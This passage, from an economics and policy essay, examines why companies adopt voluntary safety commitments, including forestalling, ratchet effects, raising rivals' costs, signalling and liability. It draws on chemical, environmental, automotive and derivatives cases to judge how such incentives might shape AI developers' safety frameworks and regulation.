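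In laboratory experiments on labour markets, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that competition nearly eliminated an otherwise large ratchet effect. This result may not carry over to regulation, because a worker can leave an employer who punishes high output by demanding more, but an AI company can't easily leave a government that does the same.

An expected law can give the most capable companies a reason to hide how cheaply they could comply. In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell describes the choice such a firm faces. If it does a lot voluntarily, it makes a law less likely, but it also reveals its low costs and may attract strict enforcement if a law passes anyway. If it does as little as the rest of the industry, it reduces the risk of a law only slightly, but can still ask for lenient treatment later. A modest framework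 from a leading AI developer could therefore reflect caution about the regulator rather than a lack of ability.

### When a company wants the law

A company may also gain from a law that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a large firm can profit from making its competitors' production more expensive, even if none of them leaves the market, because those competitors sell less and prices rise. The firm can do this, for example, through a mandatory product standard that costs it almost nothing.

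The strategy raises the firm's profit if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a rule adds 10 to rivals' cost per unit and 3 to the large firm's, and the market price rises by 5. The large firm then earns 2 more on each unit. The price rises more if customers have few alternatives and keep buying.

A company deciding whether to adopt a safeguard must weigh both this advantage and the ratchet effect. Suppose a safeguard costs 4 now and brings 6 in reputation, a direct gain of 2. Adopting it also raises the chance of a mandate from 20% to 70%, and a mandate would cost the company 10. That 50-point increase costs the company 5 on average. It would lose 3 overall, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard.

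Now suppose the mandate would also burden rivals, which is worth 8 to the company. Half of 8 is 4, so the total becomes 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, and the company adopts the safeguard. It still doesn't want the mandate, which would cost it 10 and bring it only 8. It lobbies for the mandate only if the burden on rivals is worth more than 10.

| Value to the company of the burden on rivals | Overall gain from adopting the safeguard | What the company does |
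|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | Holds back and opposes the mandate |
| 8 | 1 | Adopts the safeguard but opposes the mandate |
| 12 | 3 | Adopts the safeguard and lobbies for the mandate |

A company can adopt a strong safeguard and oppose a law requiring it without being hypocritical, because adopting the safeguard voluntarily may help the company's reputation in a way the law would not.

Recent state laws limit the use of this strategy in AI. California's SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its framework requirement, so a large developer can't use that requirement to burden them. The large developer could still gain an advantage over other large developers whose safeguards are worse or more expensive.

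### Showing regulators that a strict rule is affordable

Officials have good reason to distrust a company that says a strict rule would be cheap to follow. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a company can convince them by adopting the expensive practice before any law requires it.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one, and the clean technology costs the first firm less than it costs the second firm. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is cheap enough, but it doesn't know the cost, and its initial estimate is too high to justify a requirement. If the first firm adopts the clean technology early, the government revises its estimate and decides whether to require the technology in the second period.

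Denicolò gives a numerical example, rescaled here so that each firm earns 100 when both use the dirty technology. In the low-cost case, the clean technology costs the first firm nothing extra. Adopting it early leaves the firm's profit at 100, and a mandate raises that profit to 156 while cutting the rival's to 25. The firm therefore adopts the technology early, and the government correctly infers that the cost is low and mandates it.

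In the high-cost case, a mandate would still raise the first firm's profit from 100 to 127 and cut its rival's to 14. But if the firm adopted the clean technology alone, its profit would fall to 56. That loss of 44 is larger than the gain of 27 per period under the mandate, so pretending that costs are low is profitable only if the time after the law counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the time before it.

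If the future matters enough, a high-cost firm sometimes imitates a low-cost one. The government then can't reliably infer a firm's costs from its behavior, and may impose a rule that does more harm than good. Similarly, an AI company could adopt an expensive safeguard mainly to persuade officials to make it compulsory.

Denicolò says the conditions for signalling are restrictive. The firm must gain from the law even though its own costs rise, and it must care enough about later profits. The law must also be one that is worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must be unwilling to act without the signal.

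The American chemical company DuPont seems to have made a self-serving promise of this kind. By the 1970s its patents on CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, had expired and profit margins were low. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty, called for CFC production to fall by half by 1999. After new evidence of damage to the ozone layer emerged in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop all production by 1999. In June 1990 governments amended the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. Thomas Lyon, an economist who developed several of the models of forestalling, argued in the magazine Regulation (2003) that DuPont had shown officials that alternatives were feasible. DuPont had invested more than $400 million in substitutes, and smaller producers were far behind.

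DuPont's action was self-serving in the sense used here, but the phase-out also protected the ozone layer. Lyon thought the environmental benefit probably outweighed any loss of competition.

The oil company Unocal was less open. In 1991 it gave Californian officials research showing that cleaner petrol could be fairly cheap, but didn't tell them it had already applied for a patent on related formulas. Puller reports that the state's new standard overlapped with key parts of the patent, and that courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. Even if the research was accurate, it could still have led officials to a rule that favoured Unocal.

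These cases show that the strategy exists but not how common it is, because economists chose them as illustrations. The television study covered a whole market and found only holding back. One likely reason for the difference is that DuPont and Unocal owned technology their rivals lacked, while the television makers had fairly similar costs. Puller's model allows for both motives, and which one prevails depends on how much a stricter standard would cost the innovator and its rivals. A company's support for stricter rules, such as OpenAI's call for a stricter California law, is therefore more informative alongside an estimate of what the rules would cost each developer.

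Moving early can also weaken a standard. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modelled two firms that sell products of different quality. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a level of quality before the regulator sets a minimum, the regulator sets a weaker minimum and society is worse off. Under Denicolò's assumptions, early action instead leads to a stricter rule, so we can't tell whether a company hoped to tighten or loosen the law just because it moved first.

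### When company practice becomes the law

A company can influence what the law requires even after the law has passed. When a law is vague, organisations invent ways of complying with it, and courts come to accept these practices as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity.

Edelman's evidence comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but said little about how employers should comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces how the grievance procedures spread. Personnel specialists promoted them as protection against lawsuits before courts had given that idea much support, and courts later began to give the procedures weight.

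In 1998 the Supreme Court made grievance procedures part of a legal defence. An employer can avoid liability in some cases of harassment by a supervisor if it shows that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. An employer that had set up a grievance procedure years earlier now had a practical advantage in court.

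Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory more broadly in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's compliance structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, meaning they inferred fair treatment without examining whether the structures worked. Deference became more common over time, and it was most likely when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something the judge could not observe directly.

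The study shows judges relying on the existence of a procedure instead of evidence about its results. It can't show that the employers in these cases were discriminating, because some employers with good procedures may also have treated workers fairly. Also, most disputes end before a judge writes an opinion.

AI safety laws also leave companies room to define compliance. If a law requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk but doesn't specify a test, the developer can choose its own, and officials may find it easier to check that the company ran the test than to judge whether the test detects danger. A company that expects such a law has a reason to create committees, reports and review procedures early. These could improve safety, but the company benefits legally even if they don't.

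### Why a vague promise is safer in court

The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. In an American negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A company's own written rule doesn't settle what reasonable care was, but it can help show that the company knew of the danger and thought a precaution practical. If a framework requires tests every three months and the company skips one before an accident, the injured person can point to that specific failure.

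A broken promise can also amount to deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, including about their own practices, and shareholders can sue over false statements that matter to investors. But courts often dismiss claims based on general statements of good intentions. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive violated the company's code of ethics. The judges treated the code as a statement of aspirations that investors could not reasonably read as a guarantee.

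A company's lawyer might prefer "we will test at appropriate intervals" to "we will test every three months", even if the company would run the same tests either way. A law that obliges companies to follow their own frameworks gives them more reason to be vague, because the state can then penalise a violation even if no accident has happened. Ambiguous wording can also give both sides of a dispute an arguable case, as in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

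On the other hand, a published practice can protect a company. American courts accept an industry's usual precautions as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer that follows the same detailed procedure as its competitors can argue that it met that standard. A developer with a vague procedure or none has less evidence to offer.

This protection has limits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, which would have warned the crews. Few tugboat owners supplied radios, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

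Together, these rules encourage companies to be precise about precautions that most of the industry already takes and vague about anything more ambitious. But an honest company may also avoid giving a number it can't justify, because nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well.

### What to look for in real cases

The explanations imply different things about when companies act, what they lobby for and how they word their promises. The table includes forestalling, the motive behind the bargaining and campaign models, for comparison. More than one explanation can apply to the same company. For example, a developer might hide an expensive safeguard while advertising one that its rivals lack.

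| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | The company promises more while it can still stop or soften the law, and argues that the law is unnecessary | The company lobbies for a law at least as strict as its promises |
| Ratchet effect | The company hides or delays its best safeguards while officials set the standard, calls stricter rules infeasible, and improves quickly afterwards | The company shows officials its best safeguards before they set the standard, although a stricter rule would hurt it |
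| Raising rivals' costs | The company with the lowest compliance costs supports a rule that its rivals oppose | The rule costs its supporter as much as its rivals |
| Signalling by over-compliance | The company adopts an expensive practice early, shows it to officials and asks them to require it | Officials already knew that the practice was affordable |
| Legal endogeneity | Companies create procedures under a vague law, and officials or courts later accept them without checking results | Officials set their own tests and reject procedures that don't work |
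| Liability | Companies replace numbers and deadlines with vaguer wording as penalties become likelier, except where the whole industry follows the same practice | Companies add precise promises that go beyond industry practice although penalties are likelier |

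## What happened in environmental and chemical regulation?

Environmental programmes offer some of the best evidence on these explanations, because outsiders can check a promise to pollute less against measured emissions. US rules require factories to disclose toxic releases whether or not they join a voluntary programme, so economists can compare members with non-members.

Maxwell and colleagues used a state-by-state test to try to measure the effect of the threat of regulation, but most later studies compare members of voluntary programmes with non-members. That comparison shows whether joining a programme changed what a company did, but not whether the prospect of a law did. If companies expect a law that would cover the whole industry, members and non-members may both clean up, and the difference will be small even though the threat worked.

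### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created a public record of toxic releases, as the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* recounts. Chemical companies had reason to fear more laws. From 1980 to 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so one careless company could bring regulation on all of them. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

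The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the code had more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each decided how much to reduce and how fast, so a small cut in any kind of waste could in principle meet the requirement.

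Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for breaking the code. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rivals may punish one another.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

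Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as one would expect of firms with a reputation to lose. So were companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved at about the same rate as before the code, while non-members sped up.

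King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the code did harm. When they compared each company with itself over time, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this second test had limited power to detect an effect.

Another difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If those that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, members will look worse than non-members even if the code works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants, which could push it to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study. In their example, Dow Chemical might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then belong to a member company for reasons unrelated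 to Louisiana.

An earlier version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some of its analyses, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. The size of the increase depends on the sample and the measure, but neither version found an average reduction.

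The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

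This estimate is fragile. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, according to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The benefit appears only after adjusting for which kinds of company join. The model implies that, without the code, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about a fifth as large.

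Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why a code might prevent accidents without reducing pollution. Managers can make a plant safer fairly cheaply by giving it more attention, and the company saves on insurance and lawsuits. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and when no law limits a chemical, the company may gain nothing from emitting less of it. If this explanation is right, companies kept the commitments that paid for themselves.

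The industry's reputation also benefited. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after Responsible Care began. Better safety could explain some of this, but a code can also reassure outsiders who can't tell good members from bad ones.

Later law overlaps with the Responsible Care code mainly on safety. In 1992, the federal workplace safety agency required plants that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse hazards, maintain equipment, investigate accidents and audit themselves, much as the code's process safety section did. But engineers had been writing similar guidelines since the Bhopal disaster, and Congress had ordered the rule in 1990, so the overlap doesn't show that officials copied the code.

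### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed to cut national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* gives the second target as a cut of 750 million pounds, from nearly 1.5 billion. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that 1,294 of the 10,167 companies invited agreed to take part. Most set themselves a numerical target, but these targets were unenforceable, and companies could leave without penalty.

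The country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early, but the programme did not cause all of the reduction. Some cuts made before the programme existed counted towards the target because the baseline was 1988. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals, and Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* points out that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act also drove some reductions.

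Those amendments made the threat of regulation unusually concrete. Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, including most of the 33/50 chemicals, and gave the EPA ten years to set standards for the industries that emit them. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) describes a separate scheme that gave companies six more years to meet a standard if they cut emissions before the EPA proposed it.

The raw figures fit the idea that the coming standards affected all companies. Innes and Sam cite EPA data showing that participants' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996. Companies that stayed out also cut theirs by 42.9%, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by only 25.3%, so something besides participation was reducing releases of these 17 in particular.

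Economists disagree about how much the programme added.

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for the kinds of company that joined, they found that participation significantly reduced releases. Innes and Sam put the size of that reduction at just under 19%.
- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for changes over time that affected all companies. If releases were falling everywhere, a study that ignores the trend can mistake it for the result of the programme.
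- Innes and Sam also allowed for such changes, but used a broader group of 319 manufacturers and data from 1989 to 1995. They found an even larger effect than Khanna and Damon, with participation cutting releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year.

Studies of individual plants have had mixed results. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared plants that had made their own commitment with plants that hadn't, all owned by companies that had joined the 33/50 program. The commitment made no difference across 2,034 plants. But a company could meet its pledge by cutting pollution at any of its plants, so this doesn't rule out an effect on the company as a whole. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants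 cut releases significantly faster.

Innes and Sam found that a company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join, in a sample where about half did. Companies that received more inspections, or operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join. Selling directly to consumers, who might reward a green image, made no significant difference.

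Companies received gentler treatment after joining. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37%, or the chance of any inspection in a given year by 26%. The chance of an enforcement action fell by 44%. The EPA had officially said that joining would bring no such relief. These estimates depend on adjusting for company size, because the unadjusted number of inspections rose by about the same amount for participants and nonparticipants. Inspectors were paying more attention to large companies in those years, and most participants were large.

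If Innes and Sam are right, companies joined partly to get lighter enforcement of existing laws. A voluntary promise can bring this benefit even if it does nothing to stop a new law. Before 2025, there were few AI safety laws to enforce, so AI companies had little to gain from this. They may now hope that a good voluntary record will make regulators more patient with them.

### The European carmakers' pledge

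In the 1990s the European Union wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. In 1998 the European carmakers' association offered 140 grams by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers soon promised the same for 2009. The European Commission accepted and said it would propose a law if the industry fell short.

The promise set a numerical target with a deadline, and officials monitored it every year. But it bound the association as a whole and did not divide the target among companies, so a maker of heavy cars could free-ride on makers of small ones.

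The average reached about 154 grams in 2008, according to the European Environment Agency, so the industry made roughly 70% of the promised cut. Results varied widely between companies. The campaign group Transport & Environment put Fiat's average that year below 140 grams and Daimler's at about 175.

The Commission had given up on the pledge in February 2007 and announced a law, which the EU adopted in 2009. Like the pledge, the law measured the average emissions of new cars in an official laboratory test, but it changed nearly everything else. The target became 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and each manufacturer received its own limit, which was looser for makers of heavier cars. A manufacturer that missed its limit had to pay, for every car it sold, €5 for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company 10 grams over would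 owe €710 per car.

Emissions fell by about 2 grams a year between 2000 and 2007. Over the next six years they fell by about 5 grams a year, reaching around 127 grams in 2013 and meeting the new target two years early. Much of the acceleration came before any company could owe a fine, which suggests that a definite law changed behaviour in advance in a way the earlier, conditional threat had not. But fuel prices also spiked in 2008, the recession made small cars more attractive, and several countries began to tax cars by their emissions.

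Some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted 9% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. By those figures, actual emissions from new cars fell by about 8% between those years, while official emissions fell by about 30%. Carmakers had learned to do well on the test, and a strict law gave them more reason to do so. AI developers could face the same incentive if a law tied their duties to scores on known tests.

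### PFOA and its substitutes

Manufacturers used the chemical PFOA to make non-stick coatings. It builds up in people's blood and hardly breaks down. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with the EPA, which had accused the company of withholding information about PFOA's risks. DuPont had also just settled a lawsuit by residents whose drinking water it had contaminated.

In January 2006 the EPA invited DuPont and seven other manufacturers to join a stewardship programme, and all eight did. They promised to cut emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts left in their products, by 95% from the 2000 level by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. The companies reported to the EPA every year, and the EPA says they all met the goals.

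It is hard to say how much of this the threat of regulation explains. The EPA had no ban ready, and American chemicals law made bans difficult at the time. Lawsuits were a more immediate danger. One participant, 3M, had announced in 2000 that it would leave this branch of chemistry, so the choice of baseline meant that its reductions included cuts it had already decided to make. The reductions were still real, since average PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 1999 and 2018.

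However, the promise covered only a particular family of chemicals, and manufacturers replaced them with similar ones. DuPont switched to one called GenX. In 2017, residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water, downstream of a plant that had belonged to DuPont. In 2024, the EPA limited PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion and GenX to 10, which suggests that it considered GenX dangerous at nearly as low a level. In 2025, the agency said it would keep the PFOA limit but withdraw and reconsider the one for GenX.

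The EPA later backed the phase-out with a rule. Since 2020, any company that wants to start making or importing many of the abandoned chemicals must first notify the agency, which can restrict or forbid it. The rule had little effect on the eight manufacturers, which had already stopped, but it prevented competitors from undercutting them with the old chemicals. The manufacturers' promise may therefore have been both strict and useful to them.

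### Landowners who cut their trees early

An expected law can also make people do what it is meant to prevent. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to kill a protected animal or damage its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird of the American South, nests in old pines. Once it moves in, the owner may lose the right to sell the timber. Owners can avoid this restriction by cutting their pines before the trees are old enough for the woodpecker to nest in.

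In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested whether landowners destroyed habitat to avoid restrictions under the Act. They used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut. In 2004, the forest economist Daowei Zhang similarly found that owners were 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed that woodpeckers were within a mile.

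A landowner who looks after old trees makes the rule more likely to apply to that land, whereas a chemical company that pollutes less makes a law less likely or cheaper to obey. In 1995, officials began to offer "safe harbor" agreements in North Carolina as a partial remedy. Under these agreements, officials promise that an owner who improves the habitat can later return the land to its original condition without penalty. The planner in the ratchet model could not make such a commitment.

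AI laws could create a similar problem. If a developer faced expensive duties only after its own tests revealed a dangerous ability, it would have a reason to test less thoroughly or avoid asking certain questions.

### Which features went with real improvement

Companies improved most when they had a measurable target and expected a definite law or heavy liability. The evidence that outside checks help is weaker, at least when nobody can punish a company that fails them.

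| Case | Target | Threat | Who checked | Penalty for members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None for pollution | Further laws after Bhopal, undated | Members themselves until 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | No benefit for pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | Halve releases by 1995 | Air standards due within ten years | Public release data required by law | None | Target met early; programme's share disputed |
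| Carmakers' pledge | 140 g/km by 2008 | A law if the pledge failed | EU officials, using laboratory tests | None | About 154 g/km |
| PFOA | 95% cut by 2010 | Lawsuits and possible EPA action | EPA, using company reports | None | Target met; harmful substitutes |

A numerical target helps only if it goes beyond what companies would do anyway. German industry promised in 1995 to cut its fuel use by up to 20% from the 1987 level by 2005, and had met most of its commitments by 2000. Resources reports that the cement industry's fuel efficiency improved at about the same rate under the promise as over the previous two decades. The government then pressed for stricter goals, and industry agreed to them to avoid a mandatory rule. Nicole Darnall, who reviewed nine studies of voluntary programmes with a colleague, told EPOnline (2008) that weak goals partly explained the disappointing results, and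 that some companies outside the programmes set themselves tougher goals.

The threat of regulation works only if companies believe it. In the Mexican city of León, leather tanners signed four successive agreements to treat their waste, in return for two to four years without fines. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak* (Blackman, Lyon and Sisto, 2006) reports that the tanners mostly ignored all four. The city had no rules on what tanneries could discharge into its sewers, so the tanners had little to fear when the grace period ended. Compliance with 13 agreements in Colombia was also negligible, although a Brazilian agreement did reduce benzene emissions.

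The chemical industry provides a test of outside verification. From 2005, its Responsible Care program required members to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. An auditor can confirm that a company follows the code's management practices, but the code let each company decide how much to pollute.

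Public data may be more useful than certificates, because outsiders can judge the results for themselves. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reported in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that members had reduced greenhouse gas emissions relative to output by 14% since 2017. To tell what the code achieved, outsiders would also need figures for similar companies outside the programme.

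Penalties appear to help modestly. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a rebate on a carbon tax if they signed an efficiency agreement, and took the whole rebate back if they broke it. Studies found energy savings of 2 to 8%. *Resources* compared this scheme with other energy and climate programmes in Europe, Japan and the United States. It found that the programmes with the strongest incentives had the largest effects, but all the effects were below 10%. Incentives made a bigger difference to how many companies joined.

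The most encouraging example is in nuclear power. American operators set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had advantages that the chemical association lacked: few members, limited competition between them, and a government regulator that could act on the institute's findings. The institute twice passed its own assessment of an operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

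## What happened in finance?

Financial codes are closer to AI safety frameworks than pollution codes are, because they mostly describe how a company will estimate and control risks inside its own business. Wall Street's largest firms accepted voluntary oversight of this kind twice, first when Congress was considering a law and later after Europe had passed one. A third code, on climate risk, became the basis of binding rules in several countries.

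### The Derivatives Policy Group

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Dealers sell many derivatives "over the counter", which means they negotiate the terms privately with each customer instead of trading on an exchange. In the early 1990s the large American securities firms ran this business through separate companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had little power over those companies.

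GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, explains the firms' financial reason for this arrangement. If a customer owed an SEC-registered firm money on an interest-rate swap, the firm had to deduct the full amount from its capital, but a sister company that the SEC didn't regulate did not.

The industry offered voluntary oversight early. On 7 April 1994, the Securities Industry Association (1994) wrote to the SEC on behalf of eight firms that were willing to report regularly on their risks and controls, write guidelines to protect investors, and help develop capital standards based on their own risk models. They argued that this would be more efficient than a new supervisory structure. One derivatives bill was already before the House. In May, GAO recommended that Congress bring all the major dealers under federal regulation, and by the end of July members of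 Congress had introduced five more derivatives bills.

Two disasters then drew attention to the risks. Orange County in California filed for bankruptcy in December 1994 after losing about $1.7 billion on investments. In February 1995 the British bank Barings failed because one employee had lost more than $1 billion trading futures and options.

On 9 March 1995, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers, Lehman Brothers and CS First Boston announced a four-part framework for voluntary oversight. The six firms, working as the Derivatives Policy Group, had developed it with the SEC and the CFTC. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) that the firms hoped to head off a crackdown by Congress.

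- Controls. The firms agreed to follow guidance on internal controls and to have outside auditors tell the regulators whether they did.
- Reports. Every quarter the firms would report their revenue from derivatives, the volume of their contracts, the credit quality of their customers and their 20 largest exposures. They would identify customers only by code, but regulators could ask for names.
- Capital. Each firm would use its own model to estimate its "capital at risk", a loss so large that it should lose more in only one week out of 100.
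- Customers. The firms would give less expert customers a written explanation of the main risks.

The framework was least demanding on capital. Suppose a firm's model estimated its capital at risk at $100 million. Bank regulators were introducing a rule that multiplied similar estimates by at least three, which would mean a capital requirement of at least $300 million. The six firms rejected any multiplier, so they only had to report the estimate.

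In 1994 the industry had offered to help develop capital standards, but the group did not intend its framework to impose any. This promise weakened even though the losses at Barings and Orange County had strengthened the case for a law. One possible reason is that Republicans, who generally favoured less regulation, had taken control of Congress in January 1995. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, was not asking for a law either. He told reporters that this was partly because "I would not know precisely what to ask for".

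GAO reports that auditors reviewed the models every year but gave no opinion on them, because nobody had agreed on criteria for a good model. Neither agency had explicit authority to inspect the derivatives companies, order changes or set capital requirements, and a firm could leave the group without penalty. Officials relied on the firms' concern for their reputations and on the agencies' authority over the sister companies.

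The firms did keep their promise to report. Five of the six had delivered every agreed report by August 1996, and the sixth, CS First Boston, was exempt because the Bank of England oversaw its derivatives company. The five reporting firms accounted for over 90% of derivatives at American securities firms, but for only about 29% of the total at the country's 15 largest dealers. Banks, which had their own regulators, held most of the rest. The framework also left out three insurance companies whose derivatives businesses were largely unregulated, including AIG, which the US government rescued in 2008 after enormous losses on derivatives.

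### How Congress treated derivatives

None of the six bills from 1994 passed. Members of Congress had introduced four more by June 1996, including proposals for a federal derivatives commission and compulsory registration for all dealers, but none of those four had got beyond committee by July.

The sponsor of one of these bills, H.R. 20, later told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that industry and regulators had carried out the bill's main provisions on their own, and praised the group's work. A company that wants to forestall a law would hope for this outcome, so 1995 may be a parallel to 2026, when six AI companies promised the White House internal safety teams and outside auditors. But the sponsor considered self-regulation and market discipline the best controls on the industry, and might not have fought hard for the bill even without the framework. The first six bills had also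 failed before the framework existed.

The threat returned briefly in May 1998, when the CFTC published questions about whether and how to regulate these derivatives. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Levitt objected the same day, according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. They worried that the move would cast doubt on the legal status of existing contracts. Opponents also cited the 1995 framework, telling Congress that nothing since then justified a large new regulatory scheme.

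In November 1999 the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC recommended excluding deals between large institutions from regulation. They reasoned that sophisticated customers did not need the same protections as ordinary investors, as American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reports.

Congress largely agreed. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, signed by President Clinton on 21 December 2000, placed most derivatives between such institutions outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. It also barred the SEC from imposing reporting or record-keeping rules on certain swaps as a precaution against fraud, manipulation or insider trading (U.S. Code, *Section 77b-1 Swap Agreements*). The six firms had volunteered their reports for a different reason, to show how much risk they were taking. Still, Congress had limited the regulators' power to demand information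 instead of making the voluntary reports compulsory. It reversed course only in 2010, after the financial crisis, when it required dealers to register and report their trades.

### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

The next threat was a European Union directive of December 2002, which required American securities firms with European operations to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group. The large investment banks had no such regulator, so they faced extra capital charges or the expense of setting up a separate European holding company.

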